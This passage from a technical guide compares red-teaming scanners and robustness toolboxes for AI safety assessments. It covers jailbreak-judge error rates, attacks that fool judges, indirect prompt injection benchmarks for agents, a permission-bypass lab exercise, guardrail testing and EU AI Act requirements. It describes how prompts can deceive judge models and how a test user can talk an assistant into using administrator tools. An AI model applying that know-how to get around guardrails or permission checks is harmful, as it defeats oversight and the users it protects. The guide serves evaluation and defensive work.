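That assumption looks doubtful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked four judges against 6,642 human labels, using replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On replies to plain harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Half the replies in the balanced data were harmful, so random guessing would score 50%.

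The judges' average accuracy was 57% (a caption in the paper gives 53%). A correction formula cannot make up for judges this weak. On balanced data, 57% accuracy means that s − f is only 0.14, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of about seven points in the corrected one.

The study overstates how often judges fail in an ordinary scan, though. The researchers labelled only replies that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that are easy to classify. If a scan produces 800 plain refusals that a judge gets right and 200 difficult replies on which it is 57% accurate, its overall accuracy is 91%. But all 86 mistakes are among the replies that determine the success rate. Because of the filter, the study also can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

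Its finding about false alarms is stronger. Of the 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper's text attaches the two percentages to the wrong groups.) The raters counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would have failed, so a stricter standard could have lowered the percentage further.

False alarms matter most for attacks that try many times, because evaluations usually count one flagged reply as a success. If an evaluator wrongly flags 5% of failed attempts, ten independent failures have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Best-of-N, an attack that repeatedly tries a prompt with small random changes, made up to 10,000 attempts in this study. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected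 for false alarms.

Attacks that use a judge's score to search for better prompts have a related problem, because they may find prompts that fool the judge instead of the model. Talluri reports that one such attack, based on a training method called REINFORCE, raised the success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%. The defence may never have worked and the earlier attack may have been too weak to show it, but some of the increase could also come from the judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested a judge called JailJudge on this attack's output from Llama 3.1 8B and found that it scored a harmful reply above a harmless one only 48% of the time. Human labels would be needed to tell how much of the increase was real.

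Judges can also miss harmful replies. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the replies raised the share of harmful ones a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered the replies to deceive the judges, some judges classified every harmful reply as safe.

Using several judges doesn't solve this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges nearly always agreed and were consistently wrong. The paper recommends counting a harmful request as a success only after collecting several flagged replies to it. It also offers a set of 41 requests that are easier to judge, on which the judges' average accuracy rises to 70%. That set is useful for comparing attacks, but an assessor who tests nothing else could miss subtler harms, such as propaganda, that are harder to judge.

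### What has changed since 2024

The tool versions that Brokman and colleagues tested are now old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of their experiment with current ones. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3 are also several generations behind today's models, so the success rates above are little help in predicting what a scan would find now.

garak has changed the most where it was weakest. Brokman and colleagues tested version 0.9 and described its evaluators as mostly string matching. By December 2025 it had 33 categories of probe and used trained detectors as well as keywords, according to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025). Trained detectors may well avoid errors such as the missing colon, but the 37% figure can't be carried over to them in either direction. Version 0.14.0 also has redesigned reports, according to AppSec Santa's *garak vs promptfoo*.

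*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) reports that PyRIT can now run several published multi-turn attacks and work with audio, images, video and files as well as text. It also reports that PyRIT's evaluators can use a language model, Microsoft's content filter or the user's own code. The paper argues that PyRIT and garak demand too much expertise, but it comes from a company that sells a rival approach, in which the user describes a goal and an AI agent chooses and runs the attacks. An agent would save time, but it adds another component that can fail unnoticed, and its results still depend on an evaluator.

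Most newer comparisons list features without running the tools. The broadest is *Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape*, a 2025 workshop paper from the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Helmer, Stein and colleagues at the Fraunhofer institute IAIS collected 43 metrics for monitoring language models and checked which of 23 tools offered them. The tools include garak, Giskard and Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates tests from a configuration file. The comparison does not cover PyRIT or CyberSecEval.

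No tool covered nearly all the metrics. Toxicity was the most widely available, in nine tools. Four other metrics, including prompt injection and disclosure of private information, were available in six tools each. All five metrics rely on judge models. Helmer and colleagues note that judges are flexible and easy to apply to new uses, but inconsistent, hard to reproduce and sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Two tools that both offer a toxicity metric may therefore score the same reply differently.

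The paper also reports that 11 metrics were missing from every tool. That number is too high, because Brokman and colleagues had already found one of the 11, a test for sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user), in Giskard. The paper's own list of metrics links to Giskard's documentation for that test. The paper's table also shows no prompt injection metric for Promptfoo, although testing for such attacks is one of that tool's main purposes.

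### Agents that use tools

A text-only chatbot causes harm through its replies, but an agent can also send emails, change files or make payments. Harmful instructions may reach the agent through a web page or document it reads rather than from its user, which is called indirect prompt injection. A scanner that only sends prompts and reads replies will miss much of this.

Two benchmarks test for it directly. Talluri summarises both:

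| Benchmark | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 97 tasks, 629 injection tests | GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks normally and 45% under attack |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 tests, 17 user tools | An agent based on GPT-4 was vulnerable in 24% of tests |

The AgentDojo figures measure how useful the agent remained, not how often the attacker succeeded. An assessor needs both measurements, because an agent that notices an attack and stops work has failed its task but done no harm, while another may finish the task and also carry out the attacker's instructions. The results from both benchmarks also come from older models, and neither benchmark can include the specific tools a company has given its agent.

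The scanners differ in how well they cover agents. *Weakest Link in the Chain* chose 35 garak probes in seven categories for their relevance to agents, but these are still prompts, and garak judged the text that came back. Promptfoo's comparison of the two products rates garak's support for agents as "Limited" and lists tests for user permissions and misuse of tools among its own strengths. AppSec Santa, a website that reviews security tools, considers both suitable for a model that an application calls directly, but prefers Promptfoo when the application also retrieves documents, uses tools or works in several steps. A vendor's table is weak evidence about its competitor, but here the difference follows from the design, because Promptfoo generates tests for a specific application while garak uses a list written without a particular application in mind.

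A lab exercise in NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) shows what a permissions test is meant to find. NVISO, a security consultancy, set up an assistant with three tools and two users. The administrator may use all three tools, and the test user may only ask for the weather. Before each message, the application adds a note with the user's role, and it relies on the model to refuse anything that role doesn't allow. No code checks the permissions, so a test user who can persuade the model gets access to the administrator's tools.

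Testing whether an application runs a forbidden tool has a big advantage over testing a chatbot, because the assessor may not need a judge to interpret the replies. The application's log shows whether the tool ran. When a test can define success as a logged action, evaluator error mostly disappears. Checking permissions in the application's code is also a better remedy than training the model to refuse, because it keeps the test user from reaching forbidden tools whatever the model outputs.

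### Testing guardrails

A guardrail is a filter around a language model that blocks or rewrites certain prompts and replies. To test one, an assessor runs the same scan with and without it and compares the attack success rates. In Brokman and colleagues' comparison, garak and Giskard had built-in interfaces for guardrails, but PyRIT and CyberSecEval didn't. The garak interface connects to NVIDIA's own product, NeMo Guardrails, so it is most convenient for teams that already use that product.

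| Scanner | Built-in guardrail interface (2024) | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Yes, with NeMo Guardrails | Fixed prompts, mostly string matching |
| Giskard | Yes | Fixed and generated prompts, mostly judges |
| PyRIT | No | Generated prompts, judges |
| CyberSecEval | No | Fixed tests, pattern matching in code |

A scanner may still be suitable without an interface. PyRIT can send prompts to any custom address, according to Dheekonda and colleagues, so an assessor can use it to test first the bare model and then the complete application with its guardrail.

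Evaluator errors affect this comparison too. Suppose the reported success rate falls from 40% to 10% when the guardrail is on, a 75% reduction. With the evaluator from the earlier example, the corrected rates are about 60% and 9%, an 86% reduction. This assumes the evaluator has the same error rates in both runs, which may not be true. A guardrail often replaces the model's reply with a standard message, and a string-matching evaluator that doesn't recognise that message as a refusal could count every blocked attack as a success. Reading a dozen blocked replies alongside the evaluator's verdicts would quickly reveal this.

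Fixed prompts are a weak test of a guardrail, because its developers can collect the published prompts and block them. Generated prompts are harder to block, though a serious test needs attacks adapted to the particular filter. The assessor should also send the guardrail ordinary requests, since a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score in any scan. If a guardrail stops 86% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed but also refuses one customer in ten, the company may reasonably decide against it.

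### Matching a scanner to an organisation

Brokman and colleagues arrange the four scanners from ready-to-use to do-it-yourself. They recommend garak for teams in large organisations that test many uses of language models and want broad coverage without much customisation. CyberSecEval also needs little preparation, but it suits only teams whose models write code, and extending it takes expertise in security and AI. Giskard suits a company with one product, because it can generate tests from a plain-language description of the application. PyRIT gives the most control, including over the instructions to the attacker and the judge, and requires the most skill in writing prompts.

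Sources differ on how easy PyRIT is to use. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), a survey, says it has a low barrier to entry, while Dheekonda and colleagues complain that users have to know which attacks fit which targets and how to combine them. Both can be true, since running an example is easier than designing a good test. Microsoft's red team says PyRIT let it move from fully manual probing to "red teaming supported by automation", in which people still do a large part of the work.

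Giskard (2026) argues in a buyer's guide that counting features is a poor way to choose testing tools, because failures depend on a company's own users, data and purpose. Giskard has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells tests tailored to the application, but the wide gap between the four scanners' jailbreak rates for GPT-4o gives the argument some support.

A trial on the assessor's own application is more informative. The assessor can run one scanner with fixed prompts and one with generated prompts, then take about 100 replies that each evaluator flagged and 100 that it passed, and have two people label them without seeing the verdicts. The labels show what share of the flagged replies were successful attacks, and what share of the passed replies were successful attacks the evaluator missed. Multiplying each share by the total number of flagged or passed replies, adding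 the two results and dividing by the total number of replies gives an estimate of the true success rate. Brokman and colleagues propose that a scanner shouldn't count as covering a type of attack if its evaluator falls below a set accuracy for it. An assessor can apply that rule without waiting for a regulator, and label the replies by hand for any type of attack where the evaluator falls short.

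## Choosing a toolbox for a safety assessment

A safety assessment has to give someone, such as a regulator or a customer, good reason to rely on a particular system. The assessor should write down the claim the assessment must support before looking at any toolbox. For an image classifier, the claim might be that the model still gets at least 50% of images right when an attacker who knows its weights changes each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Testing this claim requires white-box attacks on images in the ℓ∞ norm, which rules out most toolboxes. Writing the claim first also lets the assessor define failure before seeing the results, when it is easier to do so honestly.

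### What the law and the standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The April 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of all three throughout a system's life, but specifies no minimum score, perturbation budget or tool.

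Tests with noise or faulty inputs bear on paragraph 4, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Adversarial examples and data poisoning come under paragraph 5, on cybersecurity. A PGD result is therefore evidence about cybersecurity under the Act, although researchers call the same property adversarial robustness. A team that runs only PGD because the Act mentions "robustness" has no evidence for paragraph 4. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) tries to connect the legal and research vocabularies, and also finds shortcomings in the provisions.

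Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but it doesn't mention robust accuracy. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so more precise expectations may follow.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them:

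| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as hiring or credit (Annex III) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as toys or medical devices (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

If a system is already on the market when its date arrives, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider who later retrains the system's model to make it more robust should ask a lawyer whether the retraining counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

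No choice of toolbox can give a provider a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. That presumption will come from following a technical standard once the EU has published it in its Official Journal, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The standards, which will explain how providers can comply, are late, and *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, from the law firm Cooley, gives this as the main reason for the longer of the two delays. Talluri's Auto-ART maps its results to the Act, which may help to organise a report, but Article 15 sets no score that a toolbox could check a model against.

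The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in more technical detail. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report with background on existing methods. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), explains how to select and apply formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind certificates. Its table of contents lists types of method, such as solvers and model checking, but no products. Part 3, on statistical methods, had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

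According to Part 2, statistics can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but only formal analysis can prove it. That analysis ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. If every attack in a toolbox fails on an image, the result therefore counts as inconclusive.

Part 2 also defines a "domain", the set of possible inputs, by measurable attributes. In one of its examples, a face-capture system needs faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face in view. Assessors can define a domain this way with any toolbox. If all the test photographs show whole faces, the robust accuracy is little evidence of how the system handles faces half hidden by a scarf.

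The third document, NIST AI 100-2 by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary guidance from the United States. It mentions garak and PyRIT as open-source tools meant to help developers find vulnerabilities. But according to its front matter, naming a product doesn't amount to recommending it, so a vendor would be wrong to advertise a scanner as "NIST-recommended" on this basis. The document also makes no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable, so the assessor or the client has to set the threshold and defend it.

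### Two conditions of entry

Since the law and the standards leave the choice open, the assessor needs criteria. In order of importance, they are:

1. fit to the threat model
2. validated attack strength
3. support for adaptive tests
4. compatibility with the model
5. repeatable records
6. maintenance
7. ease of use

A toolbox that fails either of the first two should drop out, however well it does on the rest. Many selection guides score every criterion and add up the points instead, and a small example shows the trouble with that:

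| | Ease of use | Documentation | Coverage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| Tool Y | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 |

Tool X wins, although it lacks the attack the assessor needs. Its excellent documentation explains how to run other tests.

Giving coverage more weight still doesn't ensure that the winning tool includes the required attack. If coverage counts double, Tool Y wins by 26 to 22. But a tool that scored 10, 10 and, for coverage, 4 would beat it with 28 and could still lack the attack. The assessor should instead ask whether each tool includes that specific attack and accept only yes or no.

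**Fit to the threat model** means that the toolbox can do what the expected attacker would do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing websites, which judges pages partly by their images. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without optimising anything. A technically demanding test with PGD and a small ℓ∞ budget would have missed these attacks.

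Gradient attacks are still useful for testing such a system, since a more skilled attacker may come along later. But the assessor should look at past incidents before consulting a toolbox's list of attacks, and test the crude methods as well.

**Validated attack strength** means that someone has tested this implementation, in this norm, against better attacks or a known answer. The attack's name isn't enough, because Cinà and colleagues report that APGD can come close to the best known result in one library and fall far short in another. For gradient attacks on images, the assessor can start from the AttackBench rankings and then test the installed version.

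No comparable ranking covers attacks on fraud models or chatbots, so the assessor has to build a test with a known answer. One way is to copy the fraud model and plant a weakness in it, such as a rule that approves every payment in one rare merchant category. An attack that can change the category should find this rule almost every time. If it doesn't, its failure against the real model is very little evidence that the model is robust. Passing this test is weaker evidence about the attack than failing it, because real weaknesses may be harder to find than the planted one.

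### Ordering the rest

The order of the remaining criteria depends on how easily a failure goes unnoticed. If a library can't load the model, the assessor finds out within minutes. But if an attack fails because it is unsuited to the defence, the model looks more robust than it is, and the assessor has no reason to recheck the result.

This is why **support for adaptive tests** comes third. It hardly matters for a model with no defence, but it becomes another requirement for a defended one. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and others, who got around 13 published defences with attacks designed for each one and recommend such attacks over merely running well-known ones. The toolbox should let the user replace the loss function, supply a substitute gradient and average over random draws. If any of these requires rewriting the library, the team will probably skip it near the deadline.

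A toolbox needs to be **compatible** with the model that will actually run. Phones and small devices often use quantised models, which store their weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a quantised model inherits the original's weaknesses and adds new ones, because the reduced precision amplifies errors. Gradient attacks are easier to run on the full-precision original, so assessors may test only that version. A sensible compromise is to create adversarial examples on the original, test them on the quantised model too, and add an attack that needs only the quantised model's outputs. The same approach applies to a model behind a filter or an image resizer.

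For **repeatable records**, the toolbox should save a result for every input. A single percentage can't be combined with another toolbox's percentage, as the worked case below shows.

**Maintenance** matters more for a regulated system than for a single research test. Article 15 covers the whole life of a system, so the provider may have to repeat the assessment in 2030 on a changed model. Even ART, the only popular older library with recent activity, has an uncertain future. The assessor can reduce this risk by keeping a copy of the complete software environment. A dormant library with a strong attack is still better than an active one with a weak attack.

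**Ease of use** comes last because checking the ordinary accuracy and the largest pixel change catches most set-up mistakes, while no equally easy step makes up for a missing attack. A confusing library can also produce a wrong number that nobody notices, so a team with no experience of such tests could reasonably move ease of use up to third place for an undefended model.

### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, an assessor tests an image classifier on 1,000 images, and the classifier gets 900 right. Toolboxes A and B have both met the entry conditions, and the assessor runs both with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

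| Attack | Correct images it breaks | Images still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 900 | 90% |
| Toolbox A | 300 | 600 | 60% |
| Toolbox B | 420 | 480 | 48% |
| A and B together | 450 | 450 | 45% |

The two toolboxes broke 270 of the same images. A broke 30 that B missed, and B broke 150 that A missed.

The figure to report is 45%, because the claim concerns an attacker who may make any change within the budget, and such an attacker can try both toolboxes and keep whatever works. For each of the 450 broken images, the assessor has an altered copy that fools the model. Reporting 48% would ignore 30 of those copies. Averaging the results from A and B is worse because it gives 54%, which would meet the 50% threshold from the start of this section.

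The 45% can't be calculated from the first two results alone. The combined figure would have been 48% if B had broken every image that A broke, and 18% if they had broken entirely different images. This is the reason for insisting on a record for each image.

The 1,000 images are only a sample of those the classifier will meet, so the figure has a sampling error. For a share p measured on n images, the standard error is

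√( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.45 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction, so the margin is about 3 points and the interval runs from 42% to 48%. This assumes that the assessor drew the images at random from realistic ones. With 100 images, the margin would be about 10 points, and a margin of 1.5 points would require more than 4,000 images.

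The gap between B's 48% and the combined 45% is also 3 points, but it can't be due to chance, because both figures describe the same 1,000 images. The second toolbox broke 30 more of them, and no statistical test is needed to show that. Sampling error describes how the result might change with other images.

The gap also affects the verdict. B alone gives a range of 45% to 51%, so the model may or may not meet the 50% threshold. The combined range goes up to only 48%, so the model fails.

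The interval doesn't account for attacks that nobody ran. A third toolbox might bring the figure down to 35%, well below the interval's lower end, so only the upper end is useful. Robust accuracy under this threat model is probably no higher than 48%, and it could be much lower. In the terms of ISO/IEC 24029-2, the assessor has counterexamples for 450 of the 900 images, inconclusive results for the other 450 and no proofs.

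Published tests give some idea of how much combining attacks can change measured robustness. According to Talluri, the researchers who introduced AutoAttack ran it on more than 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. Talluri also cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that lowered robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defended models.

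### Combining results without adding errors

Combining toolboxes also has a risk, because any false success from one toolbox is added to the total. Suppose 20 of the 30 extra images from A exceed the budget, perhaps because A rounds pixel values differently. Then only 10 count, and the combined figure rises from 45% to 47%.

The assessor can fix this by saving every altered image and checking it with a few lines of code that use neither toolbox. The code checks that the change stays within the perturbation budget and that the pixel values are valid, then runs the image through the deployed model. For a classifier, this check is quick and nearly conclusive. If the model's output can vary between runs on the same image, the assessor also has to decide beforehand how many times to run each image and how many of those runs the model must get wrong for the attack to count as successful.

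Combining results from two scanners is harder for language models, because counting a prompt as successful when either scanner flags the reply includes the false alarms from both. Human reviewers should label a sample of the flagged replies before anyone combines the totals.

The assessor shouldn't automatically combine results for different threats. A single figure for small noise, stickers and rotation makes sense only if the expected attacker could choose among all three. Talluri describes a benchmark, MultiRobustBench, that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing. This combined figure is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which threat to address first. It is better to report one figure per threat, and to add the combined figure if the attacker could use all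 of them.

### One broad toolbox or several specialised ones

A broad toolbox such as ART saves the team from starting again for each kind of attack, which helps when the claim covers several of the attacks listed in paragraph 5 of Article 15. But a mistake in the wrapper then affects every result, and the toolbox's version of the most important attack may not be the strongest.

Using several specialised tools gives stronger attacks and lets the assessor check their results against each other. However, they take longer to install, their dependencies can conflict, and each needs its own records. In the worked case, running A as well as B lowered accuracy under attack by only 3 points, but this was worth doing because the result was close to the threshold. If accuracy had been 20% with B alone, the model would have failed anyway, and the assessor could have spent the time on another threat.

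For most assessments, the best choice is probably one broad toolbox to cover the full range of threats and one specialised implementation for the most important threat. For an image classifier facing an ℓ∞ attacker, that could be ART with the original APGD code. A team with a fraud model could add AURORA or URET.

The second tool should contain its own attack code. If it uses the first tool's code, as Counterfit might, matching results show only that the two tools share an implementation.

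The assessor can save time by running the second toolbox only on images that the first didn't break. In the worked case, running both toolboxes on all 900 correctly classified images takes 1,800 attacks. Running B first, and then A on the 480 images B didn't break, takes 1,380 and gives the same 45%, apart from small random differences. However, A then has no score of its own, so a faulty set-up is harder to notice. Running A on about 50 of the images that B broke would partly make up for this.

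It is hard to know when to stop adding tools. If a third tool fools the model on only two more images, a fourth is unlikely to add much unless it works differently. Three gradient attacks can all fail when a model's gradients are masked, so a black-box attack is a better third choice than another version of PGD.

### What the report must record

Vassilev and colleagues complain that research results on defences are routinely impossible to compare, because the papers don't share assumptions and methods. An assessment report can avoid this if another team could repeat the test from it. It should record:

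- **The claim and the threat model:** what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and the threshold for passing, with the date on which the team set it.
- **The system:** the exact version of the model, including any quantisation, filter or defence, and whether the tests ran on the deployed version.
- **The data:** where the test inputs came from, how the team chose them, and how many there were.
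- **Software versions:** the toolbox, the machine-learning framework and any changes to the code.
- **Settings:** steps, step size, restarts, loss function, random seeds and query limit, including any defaults left unchanged.
- **The budget:** the norm, ε and its units. "ε = 8/255 on pixels from 0 to 1" is complete, but "ε = 8/255" isn't.
- **Results:** ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy for each attack and for all of them together, the denominators, the sampling error, and a file with the outcome for each input.
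- **Failed runs:** crashes, time-outs and attacks that the team abandoned, with the reason.
- **Untested threats:** attacks that fit the threat model but that nobody ran, and threats outside it that a reader might assume the test covered.

Teams are most likely to leave out the last two. Failed runs matter because a crash can inflate the score. If toolbox B had crashed on a batch of 50 images and returned them unchanged, a script would have counted every correctly classified image as having withstood the attack, which could raise B's robust accuracy by up to 5 points. Excluding the 50 images could also bias the result, since whatever caused the crash may also make them unusual. The team should fix the fault and rerun the batch.

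A safety assessment has to report ordinary accuracy alongside robust accuracy because a defence that raises one often lowers the other. Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting both when comparing defences. To choose between a model with 95% ordinary and 40% robust accuracy and one with 85% and 50%, the client has to decide which errors are worse.

The summary for the worked case could be two sentences: "Under white-box ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255 on pixel values from 0 to 1, the model correctly classified at most 45% of 1,000 test images (sampling error 3 points), compared with 90% without an attack, and did not meet the 50% threshold. We did not test stickers, rotation or poisoned training data." Anyone who copies the figure into a slide should keep the words "at most".

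### When to reject a result

A weak attack can make robust accuracy too high, and a breach of the rules can make it too low. The signs differ:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy through the wrapper doesn't match the known figure | Wrong set-up | Everything |
| Altered inputs exceed the budget or have impossible values | Wrong units or missing limits | Those successes |
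| The attack breaks nothing at all | The attack may not have run | The robust accuracy |
| Random noise of the same size does as much damage as the attack | The attack isn't using the gradients properly | The robust accuracy |
| Many images survive an unlimited budget | Faulty attack or masked gradients | The robust accuracy |
| Robust accuracy rises as the budget grows | Failing search | The robust accuracy |
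| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Masked gradients or too few steps | The white-box figure |
| Ten times as many steps lower the figure a lot | The first run stopped too early | The first figure |
| All the adversarial examples come from a different, undefended model | The test measured only transfer | Any white-box claim |
| Nobody has checked the scanner's evaluator by hand | Unknown error rate | The success rate |

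A success that has passed the separate check still counts, even if the attack shows signs of weakness. If B stopped too early, its 48% is no longer usable as an estimate of the model's robustness, but the 420 images it broke still count as successes. A client who wants to dispute a bad result therefore has to show that the altered images violate the rules or that the rules don't match the threat. Pointing out flaws in the attack doesn't help, because a better attack would have broken more images.
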